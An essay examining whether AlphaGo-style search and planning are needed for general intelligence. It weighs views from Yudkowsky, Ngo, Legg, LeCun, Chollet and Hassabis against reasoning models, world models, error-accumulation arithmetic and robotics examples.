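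KataGo is a good example of the kind of system Ngo had in mind. It is superhuman at Go, but it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring, although the rules of capture are the same. Yudkowsky could reply that KataGo learned shallow patterns. If so, great skill isn't enough to show that a system has learned anything deep.

Yudkowsky himself described a system of this kind for mathematics. It would learn a huge number of shallow proof patterns through self-play, and succeed through "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. It would probably need an outer program like AlphaZero to direct the search. He wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it might be enough to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach.

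AlphaProof has much the same design, combining a language model with a tree search. Its results at the International Mathematical Olympiad show that the approach works for difficult competition problems, but they don't show how abstract its understanding is.

Reasoning models took another route, and one reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing out its reasoning for hours. General-purpose models of this type also write software and play unfamiliar games, and GPT-6 Astra can control robots. This fits the comparison with cars better, because the same model is good at mathematics and many other things.

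But these models learned from text on almost every subject, so their breadth may not come from learning mathematics. Testing this would require training a model on mathematics alone and seeing what else it could do. The experiments with language models and simple games came closer to such a test, and the gains were fairly small and may reflect tidier reasoning. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that his own theory rules out very little. It allows for both shallow and deep mathematicians, so the success of either kind is weak evidence for it.

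### Is planning what language models lack?

Legg has long thought that general intelligence needs search as well as learning. In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, his interviewer, Patel, mentioned *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that identifies search and learning as the two methods developers can scale up. Patel suggested that language models had scaled up learning and perhaps now needed search.

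Legg agreed, and used AlphaGo's move 37 as his example because the program found it through search instead of copying it from human games. He thought language models could blend existing ideas in new ways but would not truly go beyond their training data until they had powerful search.

He based this partly on theoretical work from before modern language models, in which a system that predicts sequences extremely well becomes a general agent once it can also search for actions that bring rewards. On this view, a good predictor is most of the way to AGI but still needs search. In another interview with Patel, Demis Hassabis similarly said that large models were necessary but probably not sufficient, and that DeepMind was working on adding planning like AlphaZero's to them.

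Yudkowsky had noticed the same gap in 2021. He told Ngo that people could make MuZero stronger by running it with a deeper search, but that GPT-3 had no equivalent setting.

Reasoning models now have such a setting, because they can write for longer before they answer. Whether this supports Legg depends on what counts as search. If search requires a program that keeps a tree of alternatives, these models solve many hard problems without it. If it includes trying one approach, rejecting it and trying another, then they do search, but so does almost anyone who thinks carefully about a problem. This broader definition makes Legg's claim more plausible but much less specific to AlphaGo.

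The change has not convinced Legg that AGI has arrived. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026 he still gave a 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028.

According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, explains part of the reasoning. A system with a model of the world can plan by simulating what its actions would do, which should let it handle new tasks with little or no practice. Like MuZero's model, this one should predict a compact description of the situation instead of every pixel.

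Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, and no error can be put right, the chance that a text of n tokens is entirely correct is

**(1 − e)^n**

DeepSeek's R1 wrote 8,793 tokens on average for a set of competition problems. If it made one error per 1,000 tokens, only about 0.015 percent of texts that long would be error-free. R1 often gets the right answer, so either its errors are much rarer than that or it can recover from them. It does recover from some, because it checks its work and goes back to earlier steps.

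World models have the same problem, since each prediction builds on earlier ones. Larger steps help because a plan needs fewer of them, and a system that observes the result of each action can correct its predictions. But language models can do both too.

LeCun may be right that some physical tasks need a better model of the world than text can provide. But an agent that plans in unfamiliar situations also has to know which outcomes are good, as Hamrick and colleagues showed in experiments with a perfect simulator.

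### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the idea that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays poorly compared with a computer. Other animals have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echolocation.

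Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, so in practice they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

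Chollet agrees that human intelligence is specialised. For example, he says people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He also says people are bad at planning more than a few years ahead.

Chollet still calls human intelligence "general" in a limited sense, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body could survive on Venus. Legg also uses people as the standard, because his earlier attempt to define intelligence mathematically across all environments didn't specify how much each environment should count. Human intelligence in a human environment seemed to him a natural choice.

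Using Carlsen as an example also confuses how well a system does something with how many things it can do. A chess program plays better than Carlsen, but he can also learn a new game from a friend, argue about its rules and drive a car. People can be much more general than AlphaGo even if they are far from universal.

Goldfeder and colleagues' other main argument is that specialists do better than generalists. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. But as Chollet points out, the problems in our universe are not a random sample of all possible ones. Many have a similar structure, so one system can be good at a very wide range of them.

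Some experiments favour specialised training and others favour general models. Specialised training made KataGo stronger on the 9-by-9 board, but GPT-6 Astra beat π0.5, a specialised robot model, on RoboDojo. Combining Astra and π0.5 produced better results than either alone. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly recommend combining specialists into larger systems.

One proposal is to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any human task and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It would be measured by how quickly it learns. AlphaGo does no better by this standard than by Chollet's, because a trained AlphaGo doesn't learn other tasks.

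### Does a narrow program mean a narrow method?

The trained AlphaGo program's skill is narrow because of what it has learned. Its networks have learned nothing about food, so it would be no better at cooking even if cooking required a search ten moves deep. So the claim that everyday tasks need little lookahead, which is where the common argument about AlphaGo starts, is irrelevant to the trained program.

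The fact that a trained program can play only one game is little evidence that the method used to train it is narrow. The procedure that produced AlphaZero's chess program also produced programs for shogi and Go.

To judge how general a method is, we need to know where it failed as well as where it worked. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried its Atari program on Go, failed and never reported it. He had no direct evidence for this, but the same concern applies to AlphaZero's successes. If a company tries a method on 20 problems and publishes only the five that work, readers will see a perfect record. DeepSeek's account of its failed tree search is useful because it reports a failure that readers might otherwise not have known about.

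### If most tasks need little lookahead, does general intelligence?

Suppose that 95 of 100 everyday tasks need at most two steps of lookahead and the other five need more. An agent that can look only two steps ahead might score 95 percent on a test of all 100. But if a typical day involves 20 tasks chosen at random from this mix, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be too hard for it.

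Legg's test for AGI is stricter than an average score. He told Patel that once a system has passed a wide range of tests, people should look for cognitive tasks that humans can typically do and the machine can't. He would conclude that AGI had probably arrived only when they could no longer find any. An agent that never looks more than two steps ahead would fail, because people would soon try it on tasks like packing a car or scheduling a meal.

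The rare tasks may also matter more than the common ones. A person decides how to grip a cup many times a day and chooses a career only a few times in a lifetime, but a bad career choice is much harder to correct than a bad grip.

A general system may not need to search as deeply as AlphaGo. Human intelligence is the usual standard for generality, and people looked only about four to six moves ahead in the board game that van Opheusden and colleagues studied. A system as general as a person would need to recognise when a task requires planning, plan at least a few steps ahead when it does, and choose steps of the right size.

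### Can a deep planner fail at simple tasks?

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a robot must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This needs very little lookahead, but the robot has to recognise an unfamiliar coffee machine and handle objects it has never touched. As Moravec observed, such things are much harder for machines than for people.

Suppose a robot finds everything it needs 90 percent of the time, does the steps in a sensible order 95 percent of the time, and handles the objects successfully 60 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, it will succeed in about 51 percent of kitchens. Perfect planning would raise this to only 54 percent, while perfect handling would raise it to about 86 percent. So even if the robot could use AlphaGo's ability to search, it would help very little.

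A robot that spills a cup may still be able to plan. GPT-6 Astra failed every time it tried to insert a plug, but it planned several steps ahead in ARC-AGI-3.

Whether such a system could count as generally intelligent depends on the definition. Hassabis describes AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that people can, so a machine with clumsy hands could qualify. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition seems to leave out physical abilities such as walking, so they don't consider it truly general.
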